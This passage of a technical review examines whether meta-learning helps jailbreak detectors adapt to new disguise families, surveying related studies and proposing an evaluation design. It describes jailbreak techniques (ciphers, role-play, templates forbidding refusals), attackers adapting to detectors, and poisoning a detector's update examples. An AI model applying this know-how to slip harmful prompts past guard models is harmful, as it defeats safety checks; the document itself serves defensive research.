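| Mirai, which recruits devices for attacks | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Spoofing | 0.773 | 0.891 |
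| Attacks on websites | 0.883 | 0.945 |

The meta-trained detector did best on all five, and it gained most on attacks that the other methods detected poorly. But no baseline uses the same network and data without the episodes, so the gains could come from the network, the loss function or the choice of examples. The training is also simpler than MAML. The detector treats what it learned about normal traffic as fixed while it adjusts its classifier, and carries its weights over to the next round. The outer step doesn't account for how different starting weights would have changed the inner step.

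Some details reduce confidence in the figures. Roy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.990 for the flood attack, but their precision of 0.862 and recall of 0.990 give an F1 of 0.92. Several other F1 scores also don't match the precision and recall reported with them. They also say they stopped training when the detector did well on both known and held-out attacks. If the held-out attacks influenced that choice, the scores in the table are too high.

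More examples of the known attacks didn't consistently improve detection of held-out attacks. In one set of runs, the AUROC on held-out attacks was 0.899 with 5 examples of each known attack, 0.774 with 20 and 0.939 with 50. This instability makes it hard to say how many examples a trainer should collect. Roy and colleagues report that detection of held-out attacks improved as training became more varied, but they increased the number of attacks and the number of examples at the same time, so their results don't show whether adding attacks matters more than adding examples.

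### Synthetic speech

The missing baseline is available for synthetic speech. Banks and other companies that recognise customers by voice need to reject computer-generated recordings. In *Synthetic Speech Detection Using Meta-Learning with Prototypical Loss*, Pal, Raikar and colleagues (2022) trained one network with several loss functions, including the loss from prototypical networks, which classify an example by its distance from class averages. The training recordings came from six speech-generation systems, and the test recordings from a largely different set of 13.

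The measure was the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake recordings the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects.

| Loss function | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax, the ordinary classification loss | 3.44% |
| Angular-margin softmax | 3.11% |
| Contrastive | 3.03% |
| Prototypical, trained in episodes | 2.71% |
| One-class softmax | 2.00% |

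In detecting fake speech, training in episodes beat the ordinary loss, but one-class softmax, a specially designed loss used without episodes, did better still. It pulls genuine recordings into a compact group and pushes fakes away from that group by a margin. This may suit the problem because genuine speech changes less than the methods for faking it.

The experiment provides little evidence about learning a new attack from a few examples. Pal and colleagues drew each episode from the whole training set, with fakes from different systems mixed together, so every episode posed the same task. At test time, they computed the prototypes from the training data and gave the detector no examples of the new systems. An equivalent detector for prompts would always average over all the known ciphers and templates together.

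Other design choices had larger effects than the loss function. With the prototypical loss, the error rate ranged from 2.71% to 4.80% depending on the network. In a later test on speech sent over telephone and internet connections, the prototypical loss had a slightly higher error rate than one-class softmax (10.39% against 9.81%). When Pal and colleagues added training recordings compressed the way telephone systems compress speech, the prototypical loss had the lower error rate (9.21% against 9.54%).

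### Hate speech in several languages

Hate-speech detection is closer to prompt detection, because the detector is a pretrained language model and each language can serve as a task. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Awal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a detector called HateMAML on some languages and adapted it to others, using five datasets and eight languages with little labelled data. The underlying models were pretrained on text in about 100 languages.

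HateMAML adds a second test to each round of MAML. After the detector adapts to examples in one language, HateMAML scores it on further examples in that language and on examples in another. The second score has the same purpose as MLDG, since it rewards the detector for learning features of hate speech that carry over from one language to another. HateMAML uses the first-order shortcut to save computation.

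Awal and colleagues report an improvement of more than 3% over the best existing methods when the detector moves to a new language and dataset. They also found that meta-training did better than standard fine-tuning on many languages together. Such fine-tuning is the right baseline for the dispute over meta-learning, so this is some of the better evidence in favour. Still, 3% is a modest gain for the extra work.

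The "few-shot" setting also needs far more data than an operator would have for a new disguise. Awal and colleagues assume that around 2,000 labelled examples may be available in the new language. Peng and colleagues' benchmark for rapid response started with one observed jailbreak per strategy, and Sangfor's system started with 30 examples. We can't infer from an improvement after 2,000 examples whether meta-training would help after ten.

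When no labels exist in the new language, HateMAML uses a detector trained on a language such as English to label the new text, then continues meta-training on the examples the detector labelled most confidently. This could work for a disguise that the detector partly recognises, but if the detector misses the disguise completely, its early mistakes would become its later training data, a problem that Piet and colleagues found with self-training.

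A new language is also an easier case than most disguises, because the pretrained model has already learned it, at least to some extent, and people who write hate speech in Hindi aren't usually trying to hide it from a detector. HateMAML is therefore a reasonable guide to detecting harmful prompts in a rare language, but a poor guide to detecting prompts written in a cipher.

### Meta-learned attack prompts

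A trainer can also use meta-learning to produce attacks for training. Programs such as GCG run a long search for each string they append to a harmful request, so generating enough attacks to train a model to resist them takes a lot of compute. *Adversarial Tuning* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2024) sped up the search by learning good starting points.

One method groups harmful requests by topic and finds one string for each group that works on several requests. The search for a string that fits a particular request then starts from the group's string. This reduced the average search from 313 iterations to 20, compared with 92 when starting from an existing kind of general-purpose string.

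Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model with LoRA on these attacks, each paired with a safe response. They then did the same with fluent jailbreaks that language models wrote and refined. For Vicuna 13B, a 2023 model, the average success rate of five attack methods, as judged by GPT, fell from 52.2% to 0.2%. A simpler form of training on attack prompts left the rate at 42.8%.

In this test on what the paper calls "unknown" jailbreaks, mainly the harmful questions were new. The five attack methods were the same as in the test on "known" jailbreaks. A stage-by-stage comparison is more informative about new disguises. After training only on requests with added strings, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 10% of the fluent, reworded attacks, down from 37%, so some resistance carried over to a very different type of attack. Both figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't rule out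 that part of the drop came from Vicuna refusing more requests of every kind.

The learned starting points made the training data faster to produce, but a slower search could presumably have produced much the same data, so these results don't show that meta-learning made the model better at learning new attacks. Someone training a detector could still use the starting points as Peng and colleagues use a language model, to turn a few examples of a technique into many.

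### Does training in episodes help?

The dispute over episodic training began in image classification, where researchers had compared increasingly elaborate meta-learning methods mostly with one another. Around 2020, several groups tested simpler methods more carefully and found that these often did as well or better.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained a network in the ordinary way to recognise all the classes in the training set. They then froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings of the few examples of each new class. This outperformed the leading meta-learning methods of the time, which suggests that a good embedding matters more than practice at learning from a few examples.

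It may also explain part of MetaAdvDet's advantage. The ordinary network in that comparison was trained only to separate real images from manipulated ones, so training did little to make it represent the differences between attacks. Tian and colleagues' network was trained to distinguish dozens of classes. A stronger baseline for MetaAdvDet would have been a network trained to identify which of the nine attacks, if any, had produced an image.

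In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2020) took a network trained with MAML and froze all but its last layer during adaptation to new classes. Accuracy hardly changed. They then trained a simplified version whose inner loop adjusts only the last layer, and it matched full MAML. Most of the benefit therefore came from features that were already useful for the new classes, rather than from changing those features quickly.

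MAML's outer loop had produced the features, so this result doesn't show that meta-training is useless. But together with Tian and colleagues' result, it reduces what meta-training might add. If ordinary training produces equally good features, an operator can just fit a new last layer to each new disguise, much as one would fit a probe.

Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-shot Learning*, found that prototypical networks and a related method waste information by dividing each training batch into a support set and a query set. When they replaced this split with a loss that compares every example in the batch with every other, accuracy improved on several image benchmarks. Pal and colleagues' speech detector gives a sense of how much information the split wastes. Each of its batches has 80 recordings, 40 in the support set and 40 in the query set.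 Its loss compares each query recording with two prototypes, which makes 80 comparisons, while comparing every recording with every other would give 80 × 79/2 = 3,160 pairs.

This suggests that, for disguised prompts, the composition of the training data may matter more than training in episodes. Episodes built from one family at a time would give the detector harmful and harmless prompts in the same disguise, but an ordinary batch can do the same if every family in it has both kinds of prompt. The trainer still has to obtain harmless prompts in each disguise, but doesn't have to organise the training into episodes.

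The result applies to methods that compare examples directly, not to MAML or Reptile, which learn through gradient steps. It also doesn't cover cases where no examples of the new family exist. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested those cases by comparing joint training with methods designed for unseen domains, including MLDG. Every method used the same network and data and received a similar amount of tuning. No method beat joint training by more than about one percentage point on average over seven image datasets.

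The standard remedies in *When Benchmarks Lie* brought similarly small gains for prompts. Many earlier claims for domain-generalisation methods apparently relied on poorly tuned baselines. The comparisons in the intrusion study may have the same problem, because each rival method has its own network and training procedure.

Defenders of meta-learning can reasonably cite Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), whose *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* compared MAML with ordinary training followed by fitting a new last layer. Both methods used the same network and optimiser and were trained until neither improved further. Across 21 few-shot benchmarks, ordinary training tended to do better when a dataset's tasks were similar, and MAML tended to do better when they were diverse. The average differences were small by the usual statistical standard, so the results suggest that MAML is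 competitive with ordinary training but not clearly better.

Disguise families look different from one another, which would favour MAML on this account. But the task is always to decide whether a request is harmful, so they are more alike than tasks that require different answers for the same input. It's unclear which kind of similarity matters more, and we can't tell from the image benchmarks.

### What carries over to pretrained language models

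Most of these experiments used small networks that started from random weights. A guard model starts with features learned from a vast amount of text, so the argument for a good embedding should apply to it more strongly. *MetaDefense* contains a useful test of this, although its name does not refer to meta-learning.

Jiang and Pan added a simple classification layer to a pretrained language model and trained the result on plain harmful requests and ordinary harmless instructions. They tested it on three jailbreak templates that weren't in the training data. One template dictates how the answer must begin, another forbids the usual refusal phrases, and the third uses role-play. The table gives the attack success rate with the classifier in place.

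| Form of the harmful request | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Dictated opening | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Forbidden refusals | 0.9% | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Role-play | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Given these results, a meta-trained detector could reduce the success rate of most of the attacks by at most about one percentage point. The exception is Llama 3.2 with the template that forbids refusals, where a few examples might help. However, the table covers only harmful requests, and the training data contained no harmless prompts in the three templates. The classifier may have learned to flag anything that doesn't look like an ordinary instruction. In that case, harmless examples in each new template would help it more than a better starting point.

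All three templates leave the request in readable English. The same classifier would probably do much worse on a cipher, where the pretrained model may have no useful features to reuse. MAML could in principle help by preparing the lower layers to change quickly. But Raghu and colleagues found that, at least for images, those layers hardly need to change even when MAML can change them. I don't expect ten examples to teach a small guard to decode a new cipher, whatever its starting weights.

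The most relevant recent comparison on large language models is still by Zhang, Snell and Griffiths. In it, Reptile beat ordinary LoRA training after only five gradient steps on each new task. An operator using Peng and colleagues' generator would train for hundreds of steps on thousands of prompts, and no published experiment compares the starting points that the two methods produce under those conditions.

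The remaining opportunity for meta-training is probably in disguises that a guard can read but often misclassifies, such as stories and professional pretexts. Ordinary detectors miss many of these disguises, and the surface features within each family vary too much for a few examples to be enough to identify the rest. Meta-training would be useful if, using only the original 30 examples, it could achieve most of the improvement on role-play that Sangfor's guard got with thousands of generated prompts.

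## What happens when attackers react to a detector that adapts?

A detector that learned to recognise role-play disguises from 30 prompts would still face attackers who can change their prompts. Attackers try several disguises and keep the one that works, but MAML and similar methods minimise the average loss over disguise families, as if attackers drew them at random from a fixed distribution.

### The average and the weakest family

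Suppose a detector catches 99% of harmful prompts in nine families and 20% in the tenth. Its average recall across the families is still (9 × 99 + 20)/10 = 91.1%. An attacker who knows about the weakness can use only the tenth family and get four attempts in five past the detector. Even an attacker who doesn't know which family is weakest has about an 82% chance of getting at least one prompt through by trying each family once.

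In symbols, let L_i(w) be the loss on family i after adaptation from the starting weights w, and p_i the share of family i in training. Ordinary meta-training minimises

Σ p_i L_i(w),

with the shares fixed in advance. In use, the shares depend on the detector, because attackers move to the families where its loss is high. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences tested on fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

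The average also understates the value of a good update. If the operator raises recall on the tenth family from 20% to 95%, average recall rises by only 7.5 points, to 98.6%. But the attacker's best success rate against the detector falls from 80% to 5%, until someone finds an eleventh family.

### Training for the worst case

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replaced MAML's average with the loss on the worst training task:

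minimise over w the maximum over i of L_i(w).

The TR-MAML method gives each task a weight. After each round, it shifts weight towards the tasks with the highest loss and moves the starting point to lower the weighted total loss.

The earlier one-parameter example shows how the worst-case objective can raise the average loss. After one adaptation step from the MAML start of 0.23, the loss is 0.01 on family A and 0.21 on family B. The worst-case objective moves the start to 0.79, where both losses are 0.15. This lowers the higher loss by 28% but raises the average by 36%.

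In *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) proposed a compromise that averages the loss over only a chosen share of tasks, those with the highest loss. In each round, the trainer adapts the model to each task in a batch, ranks the tasks by their loss after adaptation, and updates the model's starting parameters using only that share. A share of 100% gives ordinary MAML, and shrinking the share approaches the worst-case objective.

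The table compares the three objectives on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. Each task was an alphabet, and the network had to tell 20 of the alphabet's characters apart given one drawing of each. The compromise objective used the worst half of the tasks.

| Objective | Training alphabets, average | Training alphabets, worst | New alphabets, average | New alphabets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
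| Average (MAML) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 67.6% | 49.7% |
| Worst half | 99.6% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Worst case (TR-MAML) | 92.2% | 82.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |

On the training alphabets, the worst-case objective lowered average accuracy by 7 points and raised the lowest score by more than 48. On new alphabets, it improved the average too. In other tests, average accuracy also fell mainly on familiar tasks. Wang and colleagues found that TR-MAML lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 63.2% on eight training tasks from Mini-ImageNet, but raised it from 46.6% to 48.5% on four new tasks.

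Uneven sampling may be a simpler explanation for part of the Omniglot gain. MAML drew each alphabet in proportion to the number of different 20-character sets it contains, and a 40-character alphabet contains about 2.6 million times as many as a 25-character one. MAML therefore trained almost entirely on a few large alphabets, which also dominate the first column of the table. When Collins and colleagues counted every training alphabet equally, MAML averaged 76.5% and TR-MAML 90.0%. Jailbreak collections are also uneven, with far more role-play than ciphers, so a trainer should probably try weighting each family equally before adopting a worst-case objective.

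A family that the detector can't learn causes a more serious problem. Suppose recall on one cipher stays at 20% whatever the weights, because the detector can't read it. The maximum loss is the same whether recall on the other nine families is 99% or 30%, so the objective doesn't favor 99%. Averaging the loss over the worst three families would still reward better recall on two of the others. Leaving the cipher out of training and writing a decoder for it would avoid the problem altogether.

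The guarantee that Collins and colleagues prove for TR-MAML on new tasks also doesn't extend to new disguises, because it covers only mixtures of the training tasks. It would cover traffic that is half Base64 and half Zulu if both were in training, but not a new cipher.

### Who supplies the examples?

When a detector adapts, attackers can also target its support set. The set comes at least partly from prompts they wrote, which lets them influence what the detector learns. Bad examples could lead it to pass harmful prompts that use a certain disguise or to flag harmless ones, for instance by flagging everything in Zulu.

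When a detector adapts from fewer examples, each one has more influence on it. In a prototype detector with K harmful examples, replacing one with a prompt whose embedding is a distance s from the original's moves the harmful prototype by s/K. The shift is s/50 with 50 examples and s/5 with five. The main benefit of meta-training is that the detector needs few examples, but this also makes a bad example more damaging. Generating a thousand variants of a bad example doesn't help, because they are likely to share its fault.

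Two studies of image classifiers show how large the effect can be. In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) altered some of the 25 labelled images from which a MAML-trained network learned five new classes. The changes were too small to notice, but altering five images cut accuracy after one adaptation step from 63.3% to 25.6%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference. Networks that took ten steps still reached 40.6%.

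These attackers had full knowledge of the network. Oldewage and colleagues also found that poisoned support sets were very effective when the attacker had such knowledge, but much less effective against other models, even slightly different ones. Keeping a detector's weights private may therefore give some protection, although many guard models start from weights that anyone can download.

Text has no exact counterpart to tiny pixel changes, so the image results don't show how easily someone could mislead a prompt detector. However, *Rapid Poison* reports that a small share of planted examples can make an updated prompt classifier flag harmless prompts or miss jailbreaks.

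### Protecting the updates

One protection is to have people review the examples and their labels before the detector learns from them. At Sangfor, the security team confirms each new threat, and an automatic reviewer then checks every generated prompt's label against criteria written for that threat. For new disguises, the generator rewrites the company's own labelled requests, so a mislabelled prompt from outside can't pass its label directly into the training data. *GuardrailAgent*, by contrast, updates its store without human intervention and uses the popularity of public datasets as a rough sign of their quality, although a popular dataset can still contain bad examples.

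The operator also needs to know where the examples came from, because correct labels are not enough. The altered images in the study by Xu and colleagues all kept their correct labels, and a reviewer would have approved them. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps Uber's customer-facing AI agents to their intended tasks. Its safeguards for updates include a record of each example's origin, a limit on how much any one source can contribute, and independent review. The component that proposes an update cannot change labels or approve its own proposal. Limits per source work less well if one person can open many accounts.

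*FCert* (2024) is a certified defence for few-shot classifiers built on large pretrained models, which means it mathematically guarantees that a limited amount of poisoning can't change a prediction. No such guarantee can help much when attackers wrote most of the support set, which takes only three examples in a set of five.

After each update, the operator should also test the detector on a fixed set of harmless prompts to compare each version with the last. The set has to be large, because even if the detector flags none of 3,000 prompts, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.1%.

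The test also has to be varied. Suppose an update makes the detector flag every harmless prompt in Zulu, and one harmless prompt in 2,000 is in Zulu. The overall false-positive rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points, and a random sample of 1,000 harmless prompts has about a 61% chance of containing no Zulu at all. The operator would need a minimum number of prompts for each language and each known disguise, with a separate result for each. The test needs to include harmful prompts in old disguises to check whether the detector has forgotten how to detect them.

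A third protection limits how much one update can change the detector. A cap on the change in the weights is easy to apply but hard to interpret, because a small change can reverse many verdicts. The operator could instead count reversed verdicts and hold back any update that reverses, say, more than one in 1,000 on ordinary harmless traffic. Uber's system can run on real traffic in a "shadow mode" that blocks nothing, and an operator could test each update that way first.

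Such a limit should apply only to prompts outside the disguise that the update targets. The role-play update by Ming and colleagues reversed their guard's verdict on most harmless role-play prompts. A general limit might have blocked this update, even though it was a clear improvement. Keeping a separate LoRA correction for each disguise would add another safeguard, because the operator could remove one bad correction without changing the others.

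All these checks take time, and an update that waits for a person to review it is unlikely to reach users within minutes.

### When does fast adaptation help?

Peng and colleagues write that a rapid response can prevent real misuse only if the operator is quick to notice new jailbreaks and ship updates, a single failure does little harm, and the updates also work on the variants that attackers try next. They warn that people who know how the response system works may be able to design attacks around it.

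A simple estimate shows how the first three conditions interact. If a new disguise obtains s harmful answers per hour, each doing harm h, the total harm before the update takes effect is about

s × h × (T_notice + T_update),

where the two times are the hours needed to notice the disguise and to deploy the update. Faster adaptation shortens only T_update. Suppose the disguise obtains one harmful answer per hour and the operator notices it after a day. With Sangfor's 16-hour update, attackers get about 40 answers. If a meta-trained detector cut the update to the two hours of human work, they would get 26, or 35% fewer. But if noticing takes a week, the totals are 184 and 170, and the saving is only 8%.

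Update time also determines how many threats a team can handle. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team could handle three or four new threats a month. Ming and colleagues describe a two-month period in which 15 appeared, so the manual process would have fallen further behind each month. Cutting the time from 90 hours to 16 clears that backlog, so a further cut to two hours would matter much less unless threats arrived far more often.

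Peng and colleagues suggest monitoring for jailbreaks, rewarding people who report them, and encouraging responsible disclosure, so that jailbreaks are noticed sooner. This works best if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use much the same techniques as attackers. Meta-training could shorten the wait for examples, because the detector would need fewer of them. If the operator collects one confirmed attack per hour, 30 examples take 30 hours and five take five. However, each example would then have more influence on the detector.

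The value of a faster update depends mostly on how much harm a single answer can do. An operator has time to respond if an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious damage, or if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model swear, before using it for anything dangerous. If one answer is enough and attackers succeed once an hour on average, at least one success is practically certain whether the update takes 26 hours or 40, so the faster update prevents almost nothing. For such requests, the operator needs a defence that works before anyone has an example of the disguise, such as Anthropic's broadly trained classifiers.

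## How would a meta-trained detector be built and fairly tested?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether meta-training helps a detector learn new disguises. A proposed test would start with an existing guard model of about 8 billion parameters and train two LoRA adapters on the same disguise families. One adapter would use ordinary joint training, and the other would use Reptile, the form of meta-training that needs the least computation. Both detectors would then get a few examples of families that neither had trained on. Finding enough disguise families is harder than getting the computing time, which should not be a serious obstacle.

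### How many families are there?

Most public collections contain 10 to 30 disguise techniques. Yang and colleagues used 10, and Waibl and colleagues used 13. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts single-prompt attacks into 17 mechanisms, although its benchmark includes only 12 attacks.

Many of these techniques are closely related. Of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), 19 use ciphers. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve families, but three of them are the same persuasion technique written by three different language models. People also use some disguises far more than others. In the red-teaming exercise that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes, 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario, which together form one of the seven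 families in its classification. An experimenter who merged the public collections and combined closely related techniques might have about 25 distinct groups.

### Why few tasks invite memorisation

Meta-training should teach a detector to use its support set. With only 20 or so training families, the detector may instead learn a separate rule for each family and ignore the support set. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorisation problem. In symbols, a model has completely memorised its tasks if

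p(y | x, S, w) = p(y | x, w),

which means that the support set S makes no difference to the label y that the model predicts for an input x.

In one of their experiments, networks predicted how far an object in a picture had turned from its standard position. Each object was a task, and its standard position was arbitrary, so a network needed the support set to learn it for a new object. But with only 50 training objects, a network could recognise each one and memorise its standard position. Networks that did this had low errors on the training objects and high errors on new ones.

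Memorisation can make meta-training almost useless. Researchers normally shuffle the labels in Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, so that a character can be "class 3" in one task and "class 11" in the next. When Yin and colleagues gave each character the same label in every task, MAML was only 7.8% accurate at distinguishing 20 new characters from one drawing of each, compared with 5% for guessing.

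Their remedy raised this to 83.3%. It penalises information stored in the weights that stay fixed during adaptation. Each of these weights becomes a random draw from a bell curve with a learned mean and width, and training minimises

query loss + β · KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the learned distribution of the weights, p is a standard bell curve centred on zero, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL measures how far q is from p. A separate rule for every task needs many precisely set weights, which makes the penalty large. It becomes cheaper for the model to get the same information from the support set.

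Fixed labels are enough to make memorisation possible, as *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) points out, and a harmful-prompt detector always has fixed labels. But ignoring the support set does less damage here than in the experiments with objects and characters, because general knowledge of harmful requests carries over to any new disguise the detector can read. A rule that works only on Base64 doesn't carry over. The penalty can't distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge, and the usual alternative, shuffling the labels, lowered accuracy in MetaAdvDet.

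The experimenter can at least check whether the detector uses its examples by adapting it to a support set from the wrong family of disguises, such as stories instead of the new cipher, and measuring recall on the cipher. If recall rises as much as it does with cipher examples, the detector has learned nothing specific to the cipher from them.

Adding prompts to each family does little to prevent memorisation. Yin and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse their penalised version of MAML can do on new tasks than on the training tasks. The limit is proportional to

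√(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1))),

where n is the number of training tasks and K is the number of query examples in each. (The other factor depends mainly on how much information the weights store.) With 20 families and 1,000 query prompts per family, the sum is 0.185. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 0.169, but four times as many families would reduce it to 0.102. The actual limit is probably too loose to predict a detector's error, and the proof assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones.

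### Making more tasks

A trainer can create tasks by applying known disguises to both harmful and harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues did this with 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, using short programs for most of the encodings and language models for translations and role-play. The proposed experiment needs more harmless requests, perhaps 1,000 of each kind on matching topics.

Disguises can also be combined. For another of their datasets, Waibl and colleagues used a tool with 73 building blocks that change how a request is presented and 75 that change how it is worded. Pairing one of each kind gives 5,475 combinations.

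These combinations are much less varied than their number suggests. A Base64 request in a story and a Base64 request in a table are two combinations but only one cipher. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the problem. If a trainer makes m variants of each of g techniques, and results on two variants of the same technique have a correlation of ρ, then the variants are worth about

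gm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. Twenty techniques with 50 variants each make 1,000 tasks. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth about 25. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for disguises, but Ma and colleagues had a similar problem when they built 20,000 tasks from nine attacks on images.

Variants can still make memorisation harder. If every task uses a letter-substitution cipher with a different random key, the same string of letters can stand for a harmful word in one task and a harmless word in another, so no single rule fits every task. The detector would have to work out the key from its examples or from letter frequencies. A small guard probably can't do either with ten short prompts, in which case these tasks would only teach it to guess. Variants of role-play and professional pretexts are more promising because the guard can read them.

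Generated prompts can also reveal which model wrote them. In the first run of their benchmark, Waibl and colleagues found that a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, many of them written by another Mistral model. After a different model paraphrased the synthetic requests, its score dropped to 94%, while no other detector's score changed much. The experimenter should therefore use the same generator for harmful and harmless prompts, and a different generator for the test families.

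### Splitting the data

Suppose the experimenter has 25 groups of related disguises, 20 of them older than the models in the test and five newer. The experimenter divides the 20 older groups into five sets of four. In each of five training runs, the experimenter holds out a different set for testing, uses two of the remaining groups to choose settings such as the learning rate, and trains the detector on the other 14. Each older group is thus new to the detector in one run. Finally, the experimenter trains the detector on all 20 older groups and tests it once on the five newer ones.

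Attacks have to be grouped before they are split into training and test sets, or close variants of one cipher could end up in both. Ma and colleagues put similar image attacks on the same side of the split for this reason. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism, which is a good starting point for the groups but doesn't work for combinations. A story that contains a Base64 request might count as role-play, and a detector trained on it would already have seen Base64. The training data should therefore exclude every combination that uses a technique from the test groups.

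Harmful topics also need to differ between training and test, or the detector could recognise a request it has seen before instead of learning the disguise. Peng and colleagues used different harmful requests for training and test, but splitting by topic is stricter, since two requests can differ only in wording. Within the test, every group should contain the same requests, so that the groups differ only in disguise. The held-out datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* differ in more than the disguise.

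The five newer groups are included because language models' pretraining data includes discussion of famous jailbreaks. A guard may therefore recognize a popular persona even if the experimenter has removed it from the fine-tuning data. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret partly because developers could train on public ones. Disguises avoid this problem if they were published after the latest training cutoff among the models being compared. Few disguises will be new enough, so the experimenter may have to pay red-teamers to invent some.

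### What to compare it with

The experiment needs at least five detectors.

| Detector | Training on known disguises | Use of examples of the new disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained guard | Reptile | Fine-tuning |
| Ordinary guard | Joint training | Fine-tuning |
| Unadapted guard | Joint training | None |
| Linear classifier | Fitted to fixed embeddings | Fitted again with the examples added |
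| Reasoning model | None | Reads them in its prompt |

The comparison between the first two guards matters most, because they differ only in their starting weights. The experimenter should fine-tune each guard in two ways, once on the examples alone and once on variants that a language model generates from those examples. If meta-training helps only without the variants, it is of little use to an operator who can generate them.

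Both guards should train on the same prompts with a similar amount of computation. Suppose Reptile makes 1,000 updates, each using four families with five gradient steps per family. That takes 20,000 gradient computations, so the ordinary guard should train on 20,000 batches of the same size. It should also get the same number of attempts at tuning its settings. Another guard should be trained the ordinary way but on one family at a time, because that change alone matched or beat Reptile in one of the earlier comparisons on text classification.

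The linear classifier tests whether good features are enough, as they often were for images. It takes seconds to fit, but Peng and colleagues found that a classifier of this kind lost more of its effectiveness on altered jailbreaks than a fine-tuned guard did.

The reasoning model will probably be the hardest competitor to beat. Waibl and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge disguised prompts without giving them any examples. GPT-5.4, no longer OpenAI's newest model, caught 86.4% of the harmful prompts and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. A newer model with five examples in its prompt might do considerably better. The reasoning model should give a numerical rating rather than a verdict, so that the experimenter can set its threshold in the same way as for the other detectors. Its training can't be matched to theirs, so the results should also report cost and delay. In Waibl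 and colleagues' tests, the typical general-purpose model took up to 37 times as long as the typical specialised detector.

### What to measure

The main measurement is recall on each new family after 0, 1, 5 and 20 harmful examples, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Each support set also needs an equal number of harmless prompts in the same disguise. A detector on real traffic needs a much lower false-positive rate, but measuring lower rates takes many more prompts. Out of 10,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold flags about 100 and a 0.01% threshold flags only one.

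AUROC is a poor substitute for recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, the detector that follows a prompt's path through a model's layers, on Llama 3. Its average AUROC over twelve families was 0.962, but at a false-positive rate of about 1%, MTK caught only 17.4% of the attacks. The best of the detectors that read a model's internals caught 41.6%. Small changes in the threshold can also change recall a great deal. On Llama 2, MTK's recall on one family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, so the experimenter should report results at several thresholds.

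The ordinary harmless prompts should come from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training. The same threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the protected model. Fine-tuning changes a detector's scores, so its threshold has to be set again after each adaptation.

Results from a single support set may also be misleading. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the stored examples that MTK compares new prompts with, its recall on one family ranged from 0% to 100% on Mistral. A detector that adapts from one or five prompts is likely to be at least as sensitive to which examples it gets. The experimenter should draw perhaps 20 different support sets for each family and report both the average and the spread.

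The second measurement is the false-positive rate on harmless prompts in the new disguise. Specialised detectors do worst on this measurement. In the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, the median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 14.2% for the median general-purpose model. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest recall at 95.3%, but it flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

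The experimenter also has to retest old disguises after each adaptation. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored harmful prompts with examples resembling one family that it was failing to detect. On Llama 3, recall on that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't help with the target family. The experimenter should also report the lowest recall on any family, since attackers can choose the one the detector catches least often.

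### How much the results could show

Suppose an adapted detector catches all 50 harmful prompts in a test. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the miss rate is p, the chance of 50 detections in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

So the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 detections without a miss. The prompts must also be independent. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the public prompts for one attack family all contained the same harmful request with different endings, so they had to construct 850 new prompts to test the attack on different requests.

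Large numbers of prompts give a precise estimate for one family but reveal little about the next one. If recall has a standard deviation of s between families, and the experimenter tests F families with N prompts each, the standard error of the average recall is

√(s²/F + r(1 − r)/(FN)),

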